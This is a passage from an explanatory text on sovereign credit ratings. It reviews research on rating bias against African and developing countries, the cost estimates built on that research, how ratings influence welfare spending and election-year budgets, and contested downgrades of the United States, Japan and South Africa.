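Cancelling a rating contract is a poor way for a government to contest a low rating. S&P can keep publishing the rating without a contract, and a small country left with no rating may lose investors.

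### When agencies disagree

A government has a split rating when agencies grade it differently, and the consequences depend on which grade a rule uses. Suppose one agency cuts Ardonia to BB+ while the other two stay at BBB-. Under a rule that takes the middle grade, Ardonia remains investment grade until a second agency cuts. If the second agency is copying the first, the loss of that status in effect reflects only one opinion, though the rule was meant to require two. Investors may also react before the second cut. In the Treasury bill study by Hanusch and colleagues, the first cut below investment grade coincided with a much larger rise in yields than the second.

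Afonso and colleagues found that investors in the euro area priced in an agency's deviation from the fundamentals, and that the effect was stronger for governments with more debt, especially above 100% of GDP. An unfavourable opinion therefore costs the most for the governments that have the most debt to refinance.

This result depends on separating an agency's judgement from mistakes in the model. If agencies treat debt of 95% and 105% of GDP very differently, for instance, a simple regression will not capture the jump, and the resulting error will look like judgement. Afonso and colleagues checked for such patterns with machine-learning methods, including neural networks, and concluded that the deviations reflect the agencies' discretion.

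The deviation also measures how far an agency's rating is from what the fundamentals imply, not how far it is from its rivals' ratings. All three agencies may deviate in the same direction, and Afonso and colleagues cite the herding research as a reason to expect that their deviations aren't independent. Investors clearly price agency opinion in the EU, but the three agencies may not have reached some of that opinion independently.

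### What counts as bias

Agencies can also make the same mistake without copying one another. African governments in particular accuse them of underrating the whole continent, and the raw figures help explain why. At the end of 2023, the average grade of developing countries was about nine notches below that of advanced economies, and sub-Saharan Africa averaged between B- and B. In 2020, advanced economies generally had deeper recessions and wider deficits than developing ones, yet agencies downgraded only 16% of them, compared with 55% of rated countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

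Loussouarn and Vasse, who compiled these figures, don't treat them as proof of bias. Poorer governments often depend on a few commodities and have less reliable access to lenders, so a smaller shock can do more damage to their ability to pay. The agencies have also downgraded rich countries heavily. In the euro crisis of 2011–12, advanced economies accounted for 67% of all downgrades, counted in notches.

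Whether rating agencies are biased depends partly on how bias is defined. UNCTAD's *Credit rating agencies, developing countries and bias* (2025), a review by the UN's trade and development body, defines it as a consistent divergence from what a country's economic and institutional fundamentals imply. Loussouarn and Vasse call a deviation biased only if it is subjective, systematic and wrong. A regression can find bias in the first sense, but to find it in the second, a researcher also has to know what the right grade would have been.

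### Home countries and their friends

Home bias is an agency's tendency to favour its own country or countries close to it. It is hard to detect with American agencies alone, because a high grade for the United States could reflect favouritism or some real strength that a regression leaves out. With agencies from several countries, researchers can compare the grade an agency gives its own government with the grades foreign agencies give that government. Fuchs and Gehring (2017) found evidence of home bias using this kind of comparison.

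Other research suggests that agencies also favour their home country's allies and countries with cultural or economic ties to it. Research cited in *Penalties and Premiums in Sovereign Credit Ratings* (Kapstein, Rexer and colleagues, 2024) found that the Chinese agency Dagong, which began rating governments in 2010, systematically underrated democracies and overrated authoritarian states.

UNCTAD's review also covers bias in how agencies weigh the facts. Agencies attach great importance to the foreign reserves of developing countries and almost none to those of developed ones. This may be justified, since poorer governments more often owe money in currencies they can't issue. But UNCTAD warns that the weighting may lead developing countries to hold too much in low-yielding reserves, at the expense of growth. The weighting can therefore influence policy even if no analyst intends it to.

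One study that Loussouarn and Vasse review finds that agencies' qualitative adjustments for emerging markets are systematically negative, and another finds that developing countries have to meet a higher standard than rich ones to get an upgrade. Other studies find no regional bias once they account for the quality of institutions.

UNCTAD concludes that bias is hard to prove and that correcting it may not be the best use of governments' efforts. Its main evidence is that developing countries pay more on average to borrow in bond markets than developed countries with the same grade, which UNCTAD thinks undermines the case for a systematic rating bias. That doesn't quite follow, because investors could share the agencies' prejudices and have others of their own. The figures do support the view that a fairer grade might not bring a developing country the interest rate of a developed one.

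Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn’t a good idea* (2025) cites a 2023 IMF paper with a similar finding for sub-Saharan Africa. Governments there paid higher spreads than governments elsewhere with the same grade, but the gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for weak financial sectors, unreliable regulation, large informal economies and opaque public finances.

### Why tests of African ratings disagree

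Ellis (2022), in *Are Sovereign Ratings Biased Against Africa?*, tested Moody's ratings of 122 countries, 21 of them African, from 2016 to 2020. The study used an ordered probit model, which treats grades as ranked categories and estimates the cut-off points between them. A separate term measured whether African governments got better or worse grades than their figures predicted. This term was slightly positive in all five years, meaning better grades, but never statistically significant.

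Ellis used only economic and fiscal data from the IMF and left out the agency's scores for institutions and governance, because analysts prejudiced against African governments could give their institutions low scores. A regression that included those scores would then fully explain the low ratings and show no bias. However, the test covered 21 African countries, so it could easily miss a small penalty.

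Kapstein and colleagues used a much longer list of controls, with data on 95 countries from 2002 to 2019. To avoid choosing controls that would produce a particular answer, they used LASSO, a machine-learning method that drops variables that don't help to predict ratings. They then tested 24 characteristics, such as region, language and membership of international organisations. Seventeen of these were associated with significantly higher or lower ratings before they added controls, but only 10 were afterwards. Members of the G7, the EU and the OECD still had better ratings than their fundamentals predicted, while Asian and Latin American countries had worse ones. African governments also had better ratings than predicted, contrary to the usual complaint that agencies underrate them.

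Kapstein and colleagues estimate that rating bias widened the gap between the interest rates paid by G7 and Southeast Asian governments by 63 basis points. They also built an investment-grade bond portfolio using their model's grades instead of the agencies'. It earned 14 basis points more a year, with slightly less volatility, which suggests that the model had identified real errors in the agencies' grades. However, a portfolio exposed to default risk can look safe for years before a default occurs.

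The African result is open to Ellis's objection. Kapstein and colleagues' candidate controls included the World Bank's governance indicators and commercial risk scores, which depend partly on experts' perceptions. If the experts judge African countries too harshly, the model will predict grades that are too low, and the actual grades will look generous.

An April 2026 report by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and the Leibniz Institute for Economic Research reached the opposite conclusion. According to ISS Africa's *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?*, it found African governments underrated by half a notch to one notch on average. The report also criticized the weight the agencies give to income per head. Most African countries would have to become as rich as Mauritius to gain a single notch through higher income. Income per head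 is about $10,500 in Mauritius and $511 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A regression that gives income the same weight as the agencies do will not show that penalty as bias. Chatham House thinks the penalty is fair, because income per head and the quality of governance are the most reliable guides to default. The agencies also point to public finances. The Citizen's *How Africa's 'ticket' to prosperity fuelled a debt bomb*, a Reuters report, quotes Fitch's Jan Friederich as saying that African countries have "unusual features", one of which was government debt in sub-Saharan Africa of about 340% of revenue in 2023, by far the highest of any region. Reuters also reviewed the research and found no clear evidence of bias against the region. Much of the dispute is therefore about which facts ratings should take into account, and no statistical method can resolve that.

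### The $75 billion estimate

UNDP's *Lowering the Cost of Borrowing in Africa* (2023) provides the best-known figure in the dispute and puts the cost of "idiosyncrasies" in African ratings at $74.5 billion. The longer UNDP study behind it, *Reducing the Cost of Finance for Africa* (2023), explains the method.

The researchers first compared the three agencies' grades with scores from Trading Economics, a data company whose algorithm rates countries from 0 to 100 without analysts' judgement. An AAA corresponds to a score of 96 to 100, an AA+ to 91 to 95, and so on. Many African countries' grades were lower than their scores implied, though some were higher.

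They then used data from 53 countries to estimate how interest rates and the amount of debt outstanding vary with ratings. Finally, they calculated what each African government in the sample would gain from a rating one notch higher. Their model predicts an interest rate of 5.8% for Botswana at BBB+ and 5.2% at A-, a reduction of about 11%. Reducing the 7% that Botswana actually paid by the same proportion would save it $72 million over the life of its bonds. The model also predicts that Botswana could sell $103 million more in bonds.

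| Type of debt | Interest saved over the life of the bonds | Extra borrowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-currency bonds, 13 countries | $14.2 billion | $30.9 billion | $45.1 billion |
| Foreign-currency bonds, 16 countries | $13.8 billion | $15.5 billion | $29.3 billion |
| Both | $28.1 billion | $46.4 billion | $74.5 billion |

More than 60% of the total is money that governments could have borrowed and would have had to repay, so it isn't a cost in the same sense as interest. The interest savings come to about $3.1 billion a year. Egypt and South Africa account for almost three fifths of the total. In a policy brief for the G20's network of think tanks, Tegha (2026) repeats the total as $75 billion a year, about 24 times the yearly interest savings.

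The calculation also doesn't measure bias, because it assumes a one-notch upgrade for every country, regardless of how the country's ratings compared with its Trading Economics score. UNDP describes the deviations as non-systematic and notes that one agency may overrate a country that another underrates. It also concedes that the Trading Economics scores aren't necessarily the most accurate measure of default risk, which leads Chatham House to dismiss the exercise as close to comparing apples with pears.

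The estimated savings are doubtful too. Ghana's own-currency bonds yielded 35% at the time, and investors who expect high inflation will demand high interest whatever rating the agencies give. Comparing countries as different as Ghana and Switzerland also attributes the effects of their other differences to the rating. The $3.1 billion a year is best read as a rough estimate of what hypothetical upgrades would save, and the $74.5 billion shouldn't be quoted as the cost of prejudice.

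### Default rates

Moody's prefers to defend its ratings with default records. If the agency were biased against African governments, they should default less often than other governments with the same grade. According to ISS Africa, Marie Diron of Moody's told a seminar in 2026 that the agency had studied 40 years of defaults and found a "perfect alignment" between African governments and the rest.

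Loussouarn and Vasse made a similar comparison for Fitch and S&P from 1990 to 2023 and got a less clear result. Default rates in sub-Saharan Africa were often below the world average for the same grade, as one would expect if the agencies underrated the region. In Latin America they were nearly always above it, partly because Argentina, Belize and Ecuador defaulted repeatedly. But rated governments defaulted only 51 times in the period, including nine times in sub-Saharan Africa, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions.

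A rough calculation shows that so few defaults can't reliably reveal a bias of one notch. Over five years, 3.5% of governments that S&P rated in the BB range defaulted, compared with 16.9% in the B range, three notches lower. The default rate therefore rises by about 4.5 percentage points per notch. If S&P rated every sub-Saharan government one notch too low, those in the B range should default about 12.5% of the time instead of 17%. A researcher would need about 500 independent five-year records to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The region's 32 rated countries would take about 80 years to produce that many. Moody's alignment makes a large bias unlikely, but it is compatible with the bias of half a notch to one notch that the German report found.

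The record also leaves out many African defaults, because agencies didn't yet rate the governments that defaulted. In 1996, the World Bank and the IMF began a debt relief scheme for heavily indebted poor countries, and 31 of the 37 beneficiaries were African. Including their earlier defaults would make the region look riskier. But agencies count past defaults against a government, so some countries may still have lower grades because of debts they failed to pay in the 1990s.

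Tests based on default rates and regression residuals can produce different results because residuals measure how far grades depart from the agency's usual practice, not how well they predict default. If an agency gives too much weight to income per head everywhere, the residuals for poor countries won't reveal this bias, but those countries will default less often than their grades suggest.

A negative residual can also be justified. After a change of government in 2024, Senegal disclosed about $11 billion in hidden public debt, a third of its GDP. An analyst who had suspected this and cut the rating early would have been right.

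Default rates are also hard to interpret because grades can affect them. A low grade can help cause a default, as in Manso's model, but it can also help prevent one if it leads a government to cut services so that it can keep paying its lenders. The agency would then seem to have been too harsh, even if the government kept paying because it feared a worse grade.

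## Studies of how governments change fiscal and social policy under ratings

Economists and political scientists have studied budgets to learn how often governments cut services to protect a rating, since default records can't show this. Which policies agencies penalise is a separate question from whether governments then avoid them. A government may accept a lower rating to pursue a policy it wants, or avoid a policy that agencies would have tolerated, as some did when they declined the G20's offer to suspend their debt payments.

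### Which spending lowers a rating

Barta and Johnston (2019), in *Entitlements in the crosshairs*, studied the ratings of 23 rich countries from 1995 to 2014. They divided welfare state spending into entitlements, services in kind (such as health care, education and housing), and the pay of public employees. Entitlements are mostly cash benefits that the law guarantees to anyone who qualifies, such as pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefit.

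Their regressions follow each country over time and hold constant the budget balance, growth, unemployment, inflation and the trade balance. Many rich countries already have the top rating, so the researchers used a Tobit model, which allows for differences in creditworthiness among AAA-rated countries. The table gives the change in the rating, in notches, when a type of spending rises by 1% of GDP.

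| Type of spending | S&P | Moody's | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlements | 0.39 lower | 0.55 lower | 0.51 lower |
| Services in kind | No clear effect | 0.31 higher | 0.31 lower (weak evidence) |
| Public employees' pay | 0.47 higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Entitlements, 1995–2008 only | 0.11 lower (not significant) | 0.13 lower (not significant) | 0.36 lower |

Only entitlement spending was associated with lower ratings at all three agencies. A one-standard-deviation increase in it, about 3.6% of GDP, corresponded to a rating 1.4 notches lower at S&P, 1.8 at Fitch and 2 at Moody's.

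Spending on benefits grows in a recession even if the rules stay the same, so Barta and Johnston also tested whether ratings were related to how generous the rules were. Countries with more generous social insurance had lower ratings at all three agencies, and the most consistent results were for unemployment benefit. More generous pensions significantly lowered ratings only at Fitch.

The results for S&P and Moody's depend heavily on the European debt crisis. Without the years from 2009 to 2014, their penalties on entitlement spending shrink by about three quarters and could be due to chance. Fitch's penalty remains, and generous unemployment benefits lowered ratings at Fitch and S&P before 2009.

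Barta and Johnston tested whether agencies were simply passing on investors' dislike of entitlements by adding bond spreads to the regression, and the penalty remained. They then used ratings and policies to explain spreads. After accounting for ratings, they found no detectable effect of entitlements on spreads, while each notch lost added between 57 and 94 basis points. They conclude that the penalty starts with the agencies and raises the government's interest bill through the rating.

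They call this test second best because ratings and spreads affect each other and they had no good way to separate the two effects. If investors and agencies both knew of risks that the regression leaves out, the rating would reflect most of that knowledge, and entitlements would seem to have no effect of their own.

### Why agencies would penalise spending that is hard to cut

Suppose a recession costs two governments 3% of GDP each in lost taxes. The first cuts services and public pay by 2% of GDP, so its deficit widens by 1% of GDP. The second spends mostly on benefits, which grow by 1% of GDP as people lose their jobs, so its deficit widens by 4% of GDP. Cutting the benefits would require a new law, and most voters either receive them or expect to.

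Investors want stable ratings, and a sudden cut of several notches embarrasses the agency, so an agency has reason not to wait for the recession to downgrade the second government. Barta and Johnston argue that agencies instead give such governments a lower rating from the start. They point out that S&P explicitly assesses a government's ability to cut spending at short notice as part of its methodology. Its 2010 criteria also called for lower ratings for borrowers that could deteriorate sharply under moderate stress, even if S&P thought this unlikely.

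Agencies don't consistently penalise spending on services and public pay, as they would if they were hostile to the welfare state in general. The timing of the penalty also fits the insurance theory. Barta and Johnston used an error-correction model, which separates a rating's immediate reaction from the level it eventually settles at. In the long run, an increase in entitlement spending of 1.6% of GDP lowered a government's rating by one notch at Fitch, and an increase of 2.2% to 2.4% did so at Moody's and S&P. An immediate one-notch cut would require spending to rise within a year by almost 10% of GDP for Moody's and by more than 15% for Fitch. However, agencies change ratings slowly for almost any reason, so a delayed penalty is weak evidence of their motive.

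If the insurance theory is right, hard-wiring affects the content of ratings as well as their consequences. Rules that force investors to trade after a downgrade make stable ratings valuable, which gives agencies a reason to give lower ratings to governments with benefits they can't easily cut. Barta and Johnston object that public regulation thereby helps penalize choices that belong to voters. They treat this insurance as separate from creditworthiness, but a government that can't cut spending in a recession may be a riskier borrower. The penalty is excessive only if it exceeds the extra risk, which they don't measure.

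### Parties and politics in rating decisions

The same regressions show ratings less than a notch lower under Social Democratic governments than under conservative or liberal ones. Ratings were lower still under Christian Democratic governments, in some models by more than a notch, which simple prejudice against the left wouldn't explain. Barta and Johnston point out that Christian Democratic governments presided over the most generous social insurance in their sample. But each regression already accounts for one kind of welfare spending, so the penalty on these parties probably reflects something more, such as what agencies expect them to spend in future.

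Analysts' own politics could also affect ratings. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2018), in *Partisan Professionals*, matched American credit analysts with voter registration records and found that those who did not belong to the president's party were more likely to downgrade companies. This suggests that political views can affect professional judgements of risk, but a bias that reverses when the presidency changes party would not produce a steady penalty on the left.

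Moody's has said it is "agnostic" about whether a government balances its budget by raising taxes or cutting spending. Barta and Makszin (2020), in *The strings of the 'golden straightjacket'*, tested such claims of neutrality against 635 reports in which S&P explained its ratings of 40 European countries between 1999 and 2012. They counted terms related to politics, policy, the economy and public finances. Politics and policy made up more than a third of the content, and S&P commented on matters such as welfare reform and privatisation. S&P also warned in the outlook section how future political decisions could affect the rating, which Barta and Makszin liken to putting a price tag on those decisions.

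S&P examined policy closely in every group of countries throughout the period. Before the global financial crisis, it paid much less attention to the politics of rich countries and of those that joined the EU in 2004, but afterwards politics featured heavily everywhere. Word counts show what S&P discussed, but not how much it mattered to the rating. For example, an analyst might mention a pension reform only because it will reduce the deficit.

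### What investors told Mosley

Older research asked how much freedom bond markets leave governments. For *Room to Move* (2000), the political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed professional investors in the first half of 1997, mainly in London and Frankfurt, and did a second round in the autumn of 1998, after the Asian crisis. The investors said that for rich countries they watched a few indicators, such as inflation, the deficit and public debt, and cared much less about the policies behind them. Mosley concluded that markets put "strong but narrowly defined" pressure on rich democracies, which leaves them room to choose their own welfare policies.

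Mosley's statistical analysis of interest rates broadly matched the interviews. Barta and Johnston note that it also found effects for some politically sensitive policies, although these were small compared with the effects of the main totals. The investors she interviewed may not have been typical. Mosley (2019), in *Reflections*, recalls contacting investors by letter and meeting those who replied, and says she would now publish more about who agreed to meet and who didn't.

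The later findings on ratings could explain why investors said they did not care about welfare policy while interest rates responded to it. A fund manager who never reads a pension law may still react to it by following a rating based partly on pensions. The investors could have described their own habits correctly without noticing this indirect effect, and governments would then have had less freedom over welfare policy than the interviews implied.

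The date of Mosley's interviews also matters, because in Barta and Johnston's data the penalties that S&P and Moody's apply to entitlement spending are hard to detect before 2009. Mosley may have been right about the 1990s, and the pressure may have grown after the financial crisis left rich governments with much larger debts.

### Borrowing before elections

Governments are most tempted to overspend just before an election, when a tax cut or a new road may win votes and the cost falls on later budgets. Economists call the resulting rise and fall in deficits a political budget cycle. Hanusch and Vaaler (2013), in *Credit rating agencies and elections in emerging democracies*, tested whether ratings dampen this cycle. They used 141 annual budgets, 32 of them from election years, from 18 newer presidential democracies, including Brazil, Poland and the Philippines, between 1989 and 2004.

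In their main model, the effect of an election on the budget balance, as a percentage of GDP, is

−2.5 + 0.54 × rating

where a rating of B- counts as 1 and each notch above it adds 1. An election therefore widens the deficit by about 2% of GDP in a country rated B-, makes almost no difference at BB, and narrows the deficit by 1.2% at BBB-. In years without elections, governments with higher ratings borrowed more. Hanusch and Vaaler see a bargain in this, in which governments hold back before elections and get better access to credit the rest of the time.

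The result depends on the method. In an ordinary regression that allows for permanent differences between countries, the estimates are about half as large and not statistically significant. They become significant with system GMM, a technique that uses earlier values of the variables as instruments to account for the effect of budgets on ratings. But the estimates rely on at least 71 instruments for only 141 observations, and that many can bring back the bias the technique is meant to remove. A high rating may also reflect laws or voters that already restrain politicians.

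Hanusch and Vaaler (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Fiscal Responsibility*, used data on 63 countries from 2002 to 2011 to compare governments that entered an election year with different rating outlooks. Those with a negative outlook ran smaller deficits than those with a stable or positive one. A government can still act on the warning of a negative outlook, so this comparison is better evidence of discipline than one based on the level of the rating. But the deficits may also have been smaller because lenders were less willing to finance these governments, whatever they wanted to spend.

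Politicians have reason to fear a downgrade before an election, because governments that entered an election year just after one were 27 percentage points more likely to lose. The researchers write in a World Bank blog post that this doesn't depend on the size of the deficit or the debt, but that such downgrades were rare. Voters may have been punishing governments for a bad economy that the agencies had also noticed. Still, Cunha and colleagues found that American voters rewarded incumbents for upgrades that came only from a change in the rating scale, so some of the effect probably comes from the rating itself.

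Hanusch and Vaaler compare ratings to fiscal rules, the legal limits that some countries place on deficits or debt. Restraint in pre-election borrowing was strongest in poorer countries with weak ratings, whereas their earlier study found more restraint among governments with better ratings. One study measured the level of the rating and the other measured the threat of losing it, so both findings could be correct. Hanusch and Vaaler regard pre-election borrowing as mostly inefficient, but they tested only its size, not how governments spent the money.

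### Debt after an upgrade

A government with a better rating could use the cheaper credit to borrow more. Duygun, Ozturk and Shaban (2016), in *The Role of Sovereign Credit Ratings in Fiscal Discipline*, tested this in 93 countries from 1999 to 2010. Governments with higher ratings later had more debt, although each additional notch added less. The researchers think slow-moving ratings encourage this, because a government with a high grade can borrow cheaply and expects to keep the grade even if its finances get worse.

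They also expected politicians to spend the gains from an upgrade before the next election. Instead, debt tended to fall as a share of GDP in the year after an upgrade, and the budget balance improved. The fall in debt was larger in countries with more effective governments, as measured by the World Bank.

But the regression treats upgrades and downgrades as having equal and opposite effects, so the finding that debt falls after upgrades also means that debt rises after downgrades, which does not suggest discipline. The results held when Duygun and colleagues left out the crisis years 2009 and 2010. Their sample also excluded governments rated Caa2 or lower, such as Argentina and Ukraine, so the results provide little evidence about countries close to default.

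National debt often falls after an upgrade, but agencies tend to upgrade governments whose finances are already improving, and debt may keep falling for the same reasons. When Moody's raised American cities' ratings without any improvement in their finances, the cities borrowed more. A better rating by itself may therefore encourage borrowing.

### Health and education after a downgrade

Deficit and debt figures don't show which services a government cuts. *Sovereign Credit Rating* (Vijaya, 2025) examined changes in Moody's ratings of 133 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that downgrades reduced the share of government spending on health and education, while the share spent on interest increased.

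Part of this could be arithmetic. Suppose Ardonia spends $12 billion a year, including $3.6 billion (30%) on health and education, and a downgrade adds $600 million to its interest bill. If the government borrows the extra money and cuts nothing, health and education still fall to 28.6% of total spending. To find out whether people lost services, a researcher would need to look at spending per person after inflation and separate the effects of the downgrade from those of the crisis that led to it.

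Critics also object to how agencies assess budgets. Vijaya and Eichacker (2026), in *A Feminist Perspective on the Urgent Need for Reforms in Sovereign Credit Ratings*, argue that the methodologies reward low debt and falling expenditure whatever the money is for. Spending on schools or clinics may raise growth and improve a country's ability to repay, but mostly after the five to ten years the indicators cover. When governments cut care services, women do much of the work unpaid. The article quotes a 2022 Fitch commentary on Latin America that listed "withdrawal of generous pandemic benefits" among the positives and pressure for lasting social support among the concerns.

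Barta and Johnston's results complicate this criticism, at least for rich countries, where agencies did not consistently penalise spending on health care and education. They argue that agencies tolerate this spending because governments can cut it quickly. If so, health care and education do the least harm to a rating but are also the first services to be cut when a government needs to save money. This would fit Vijaya's finding, although the two studies cover mostly different countries.

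### Austerity after another country's shock

After the 2008 financial crisis, Germany planned to reduce its deficit by €80 billion even though it could borrow more cheaply than ever. Chancellor Angela Merkel described austerity as a way to send "a very important signal". *Signalling Fiscal Austerity* (Gibert, 2015) models why a government with good credit might choose austerity.

In the model, some governments are better able than others to raise taxes and repay their debts, but lenders can't tell which. Strong governments find it easier to reduce their debt, so they can prove their strength by cutting it further than weak ones would. Suppose a government gains 2 from being recognised as strong, but loses 1 by making the necessary cuts if it is strong and 3 if it is weak. Only the strong government makes the cuts, and lenders can then identify it. But if a good rating already gives it 1.5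 of the 2, the cuts would gain it only another 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would lose. In the model, governments therefore tighten more when ratings are less informative.

Gibert tested this with data on 58 countries from 1980 to 2011. Budgets were slightly tighter in years when ratings and bond yields agreed less closely, which suggests that investors trusted ratings less. But a worldwide crisis could cause both, and the effect was not significant in emerging markets.

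A second test controls for whatever affects all countries in the same year. Gibert identified countries whose yields changed unusually sharply while their rating stayed the same, then examined the budgets of other countries in the same rating category. For each such shock, the other countries tightened their budgets the next year by a quarter to half a percent of GDP, depending on the measure. The test excluded countries with their own shock or rating change and controlled for each country's own yield and debt.

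A government may change its budget because of what happened to another country with a similar rating. Gibert argues that general caution would have led every country in the category to tighten its budget, but only some did. However, there were only four categories, and countries in the same one may also share banks or trading partners, so the trouble could spread through those links instead.

This kind of austerity resembles lock-in because the penalty for refusing it depends on what similar governments do, as in the third condition for lock-in. A strong government in the model has to tighten only because lenders would otherwise mistake it for a weak one. If lenders didn't expect strong governments to tighten, it could keep borrowing without raising suspicion.

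In the model, legal limits on debt can also backfire. If a common limit stops a weak government from borrowing as much as it would like, that government has less to lose by imitating a strong one. The strong government then has to cut even further to stand out, and both can end up worse off. A reliable rating has the opposite effect, because strong governments don't need to make unnecessary cuts to be identified.

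### A restraint on waste or a limit on welfare

Supporters argue that ratings stop politicians from borrowing to win elections and leaving the debt to their successors. Hanusch and Vaaler consider this a public service, and have proposed that the World Bank issue ratings itself. Critics object that unelected private firms penalise policies that voters chose. *Rating Politics* (Barta 2024), a summary of Barta's book with Johnston, calls this a violation of democratic sovereignty. It also argues that the penalties may harm growth and political stability, and so weaken a country's ability to pay its debts.

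Both could be true, since a rating might prevent a wasteful tax cut in one country and discourage sick pay in another. The strongest evidence for the critical reading is that Barta and Johnston found a penalty on entitlements while holding the budget balance constant. By their estimates, a government that raises taxes to pay for generous benefits would still get a lower rating than one that offers less, despite borrowing no more. They don't show that governments cut benefits in response. In Britain, the finance minister George Osborne justified austerity after 2010 partly by the need to keep the country's AAA rating, but a government may cite its rating to support cuts it wanted anyway.

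Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by tracking each type of spending before and after a negative outlook. If ratings mainly restrain election spending, the usual pre-election increase should disappear while permanent benefits stay the same. If ratings limit welfare choices, benefits should also shrink in years without elections, even under governments that won office by promising to expand them and had raised taxes to pay for the expansion.

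A further test would compare how much recessions worsen public finances in countries with large and small entitlements. If the difference justifies the gap in their ratings, the agencies are giving lenders a fair warning, even if voters dislike it. If it doesn't, governments with large entitlements are paying more to borrow than their risk warrants.

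## Case records of contested downgrades and attempts to escape the agencies

Governments seldom admit to changing a budget for the sake of a rating, and we can rarely infer their motives from budget data. But some downgrades led to public arguments. In these cases we can compare what the agency objected to, what the government disputed, what happened to interest rates and whether policy changed.

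### The United States

On 5 August 2011, Standard & Poor's (S&P) cut the United States' credit rating below AAA for the first time, to AA+. Three days earlier, Congress had ended a standoff over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, by passing the Budget Control Act. The act reduced projected deficits by more than $2 trillion over ten years, but S&P had wanted $4 trillion. In *United States of America Long-Term Rating Lowered To 'AA+'* (2011), S&P also blamed "the difficulty in framing a consensus on fiscal policy".

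The Treasury saw S&P's downgrade report before publication and objected that it overstated future deficits by $2 trillion. The Budget Control Act had capped the spending that Congress approves each year. Official forecasters measured the savings against a baseline in which this spending grows with inflation, while S&P had used a higher baseline in which it grows as fast as the economy. In its reply, Standard & Poor's (2011) published the projected government debt under both assumptions.

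| Year | S&P's first projection | Corrected projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $14.7 trillion (81% of GDP) | $14.5 trillion (79%) |
| 2021 | $22.1 trillion (93% of GDP) | $20.1 trillion (85%) |

S&P adopted the Treasury's baseline but kept the downgrade. It said that ratings are based mainly on the outlook for the next three to five years, and that the figures for that period had hardly changed. The Treasury official John Bellows, in a post reprinted as ENEWSPF's *Just the Facts* (2011), called the mistake "a basic math error of significant consequence" and accused S&P of replacing an economic reason with a political one. S&P later denied any "error" in a letter published as The Bond Buyer's *S&P Defends Its Downgrade*. Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011) also argued that the two sides had used different assumptions and that neither had made an arithmetic error.

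A post on the Tax Policy Center blog called S&P's choice of baseline understandable but "remarkably sloppy", and said S&P's reply was too dismissive. S&P had cited the path of the debt as one reason for the downgrade, and eight percentage points of GDP is a large change in that path. But the correction doesn't prove that the United States deserved AAA, because debt still rose under the lower projection.

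The US government found a serious flaw in S&P's analysis before publication but couldn't stop the downgrade. Even so, its borrowing costs did not visibly rise afterward. The ten-year yield had touched 2.34% that Friday before the announcement, according to The Independent, and ended the day near 2.6%. By Tuesday it had fallen to about 2.2%, as investors sold shares and bought the bonds that S&P had just downgraded. The worsening euro crisis also made American bonds attractive.

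The downgrade did not settle the budget dispute either. Democrats cited it to demand more revenue, and Republicans cited it to demand spending cuts. A joint committee set up to find further savings failed in November.

Fitch made the same one-notch cut in August 2023, citing rising deficits, high debt and repeated standoffs over the debt ceiling. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called the decision arbitrary and based on outdated data. The ten-year yield then rose from about 4% to almost 5% by October, but the economy was strong, the Treasury was selling more bonds, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates high.

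In May 2025 Moody's removed the last of the United States' three top ratings, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the agency as a lagging indicator. The thirty-year yield passed 5% on the next trading day. Less than a week after the downgrade, the House passed a tax and spending bill, which became law in July. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

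None of the three agencies had downgraded the United States again by late 2026. S&P affirmed its AA+ rating in June (KELO-AM, *S&P affirms ‘AA+’ credit rating for US, cites economic resilience*, 2026) and said it expected tariff revenue to help contain the deficit. Fitch affirmed its own AA+ in August, partly because the dollar is the world's main reserve currency (trend, *Fitch bestätigt Bonitätsnote der USA mit "AA+"*, 2026). The dollar's reserve status thus supports the rating as well as demand for US bonds. Fitch expects a general government deficit of 7.6% of GDP in 2027, the highest of any country in the AA category (Anadolu Ajansı, *Fitch*, 2026).

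### Japan in 2002

In May 2002 Moody's cut Japan's own-currency rating by two notches to A2, below Botswana's. It argued that public debt was approaching levels no rich country had reached since the Second World War.

Japan's finance ministry had already written to the three large agencies in April. It called default on own-currency debt unthinkable for a rich country and asked the agencies what kind of default they had in mind. It also pointed out that Japan had the world's largest surplus of savings and that almost all of its lenders were Japanese.

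Investors seemed to agree with the ministry. The ten-year yield was about 1.4% at the time of the downgrade and below 0.5% a year later. Prices were falling, and the central bank was holding short-term interest rates near zero and buying government bonds. R&I, a Japanese agency, kept the government at AAA until 2011.

Japan's debt kept growing, yet Moody's began to raise the country's rating again in 2007. Moody's cut the rating to A1 in 2014, soon after Prime Minister Shinzo Abe postponed a sales tax increase, but borrowing stayed cheap. Yields rose substantially only when inflation returned and the central bank began to raise interest rates in 2024. By early 2026 the ten-year yield was above 2%, which makes such a large debt much more expensive to service.

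### South Africa

S&P cut South Africa's foreign-currency rating to BB+ on 3 April 2017, days after President Jacob Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Pravin Gordhan. The government did not dispute S&P's figures. SAnews' *Government notes rating decision* (2017) reported that the Treasury stressed that 90% of its debt was in rand and still rated investment grade. The new minister, Malusi Gigaba, promised to stabilise the debt.

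That protection lasted only until November, when S&P cut the rand rating below investment grade as well. Fitch had lowered both ratings in April. The ten-year rand yield rose from a little over 8% to about 9% around the first downgrade, but part of the increase came before it, when investors learned that Gordhan might lose his post.

In 2018 South Africa raised value-added tax from 14% to 15%, the first increase in 25 years. Moody's was the only one of the three major agencies that still rated the country investment grade, and it kept that rating in March. The government wanted to avoid another downgrade, but it also had a large revenue shortfall and had promised free university education to poorer students, so pressure from the agencies was not the only reason for the increase.

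Moody's finally cut the rating to Ba1 on 27 March 2020, the first day of South Africa's pandemic lockdown, and a major global bond index dropped the country a month later. The ten-year yield had already jumped from about 9% to more than 12% in the worldwide sell-off, and it fell in the weeks after the downgrade. In November 2025 S&P raised the foreign-currency rating to BB, still two notches below investment grade, in its first upgrade of the country in about two decades.

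### The euro area in 2011–12

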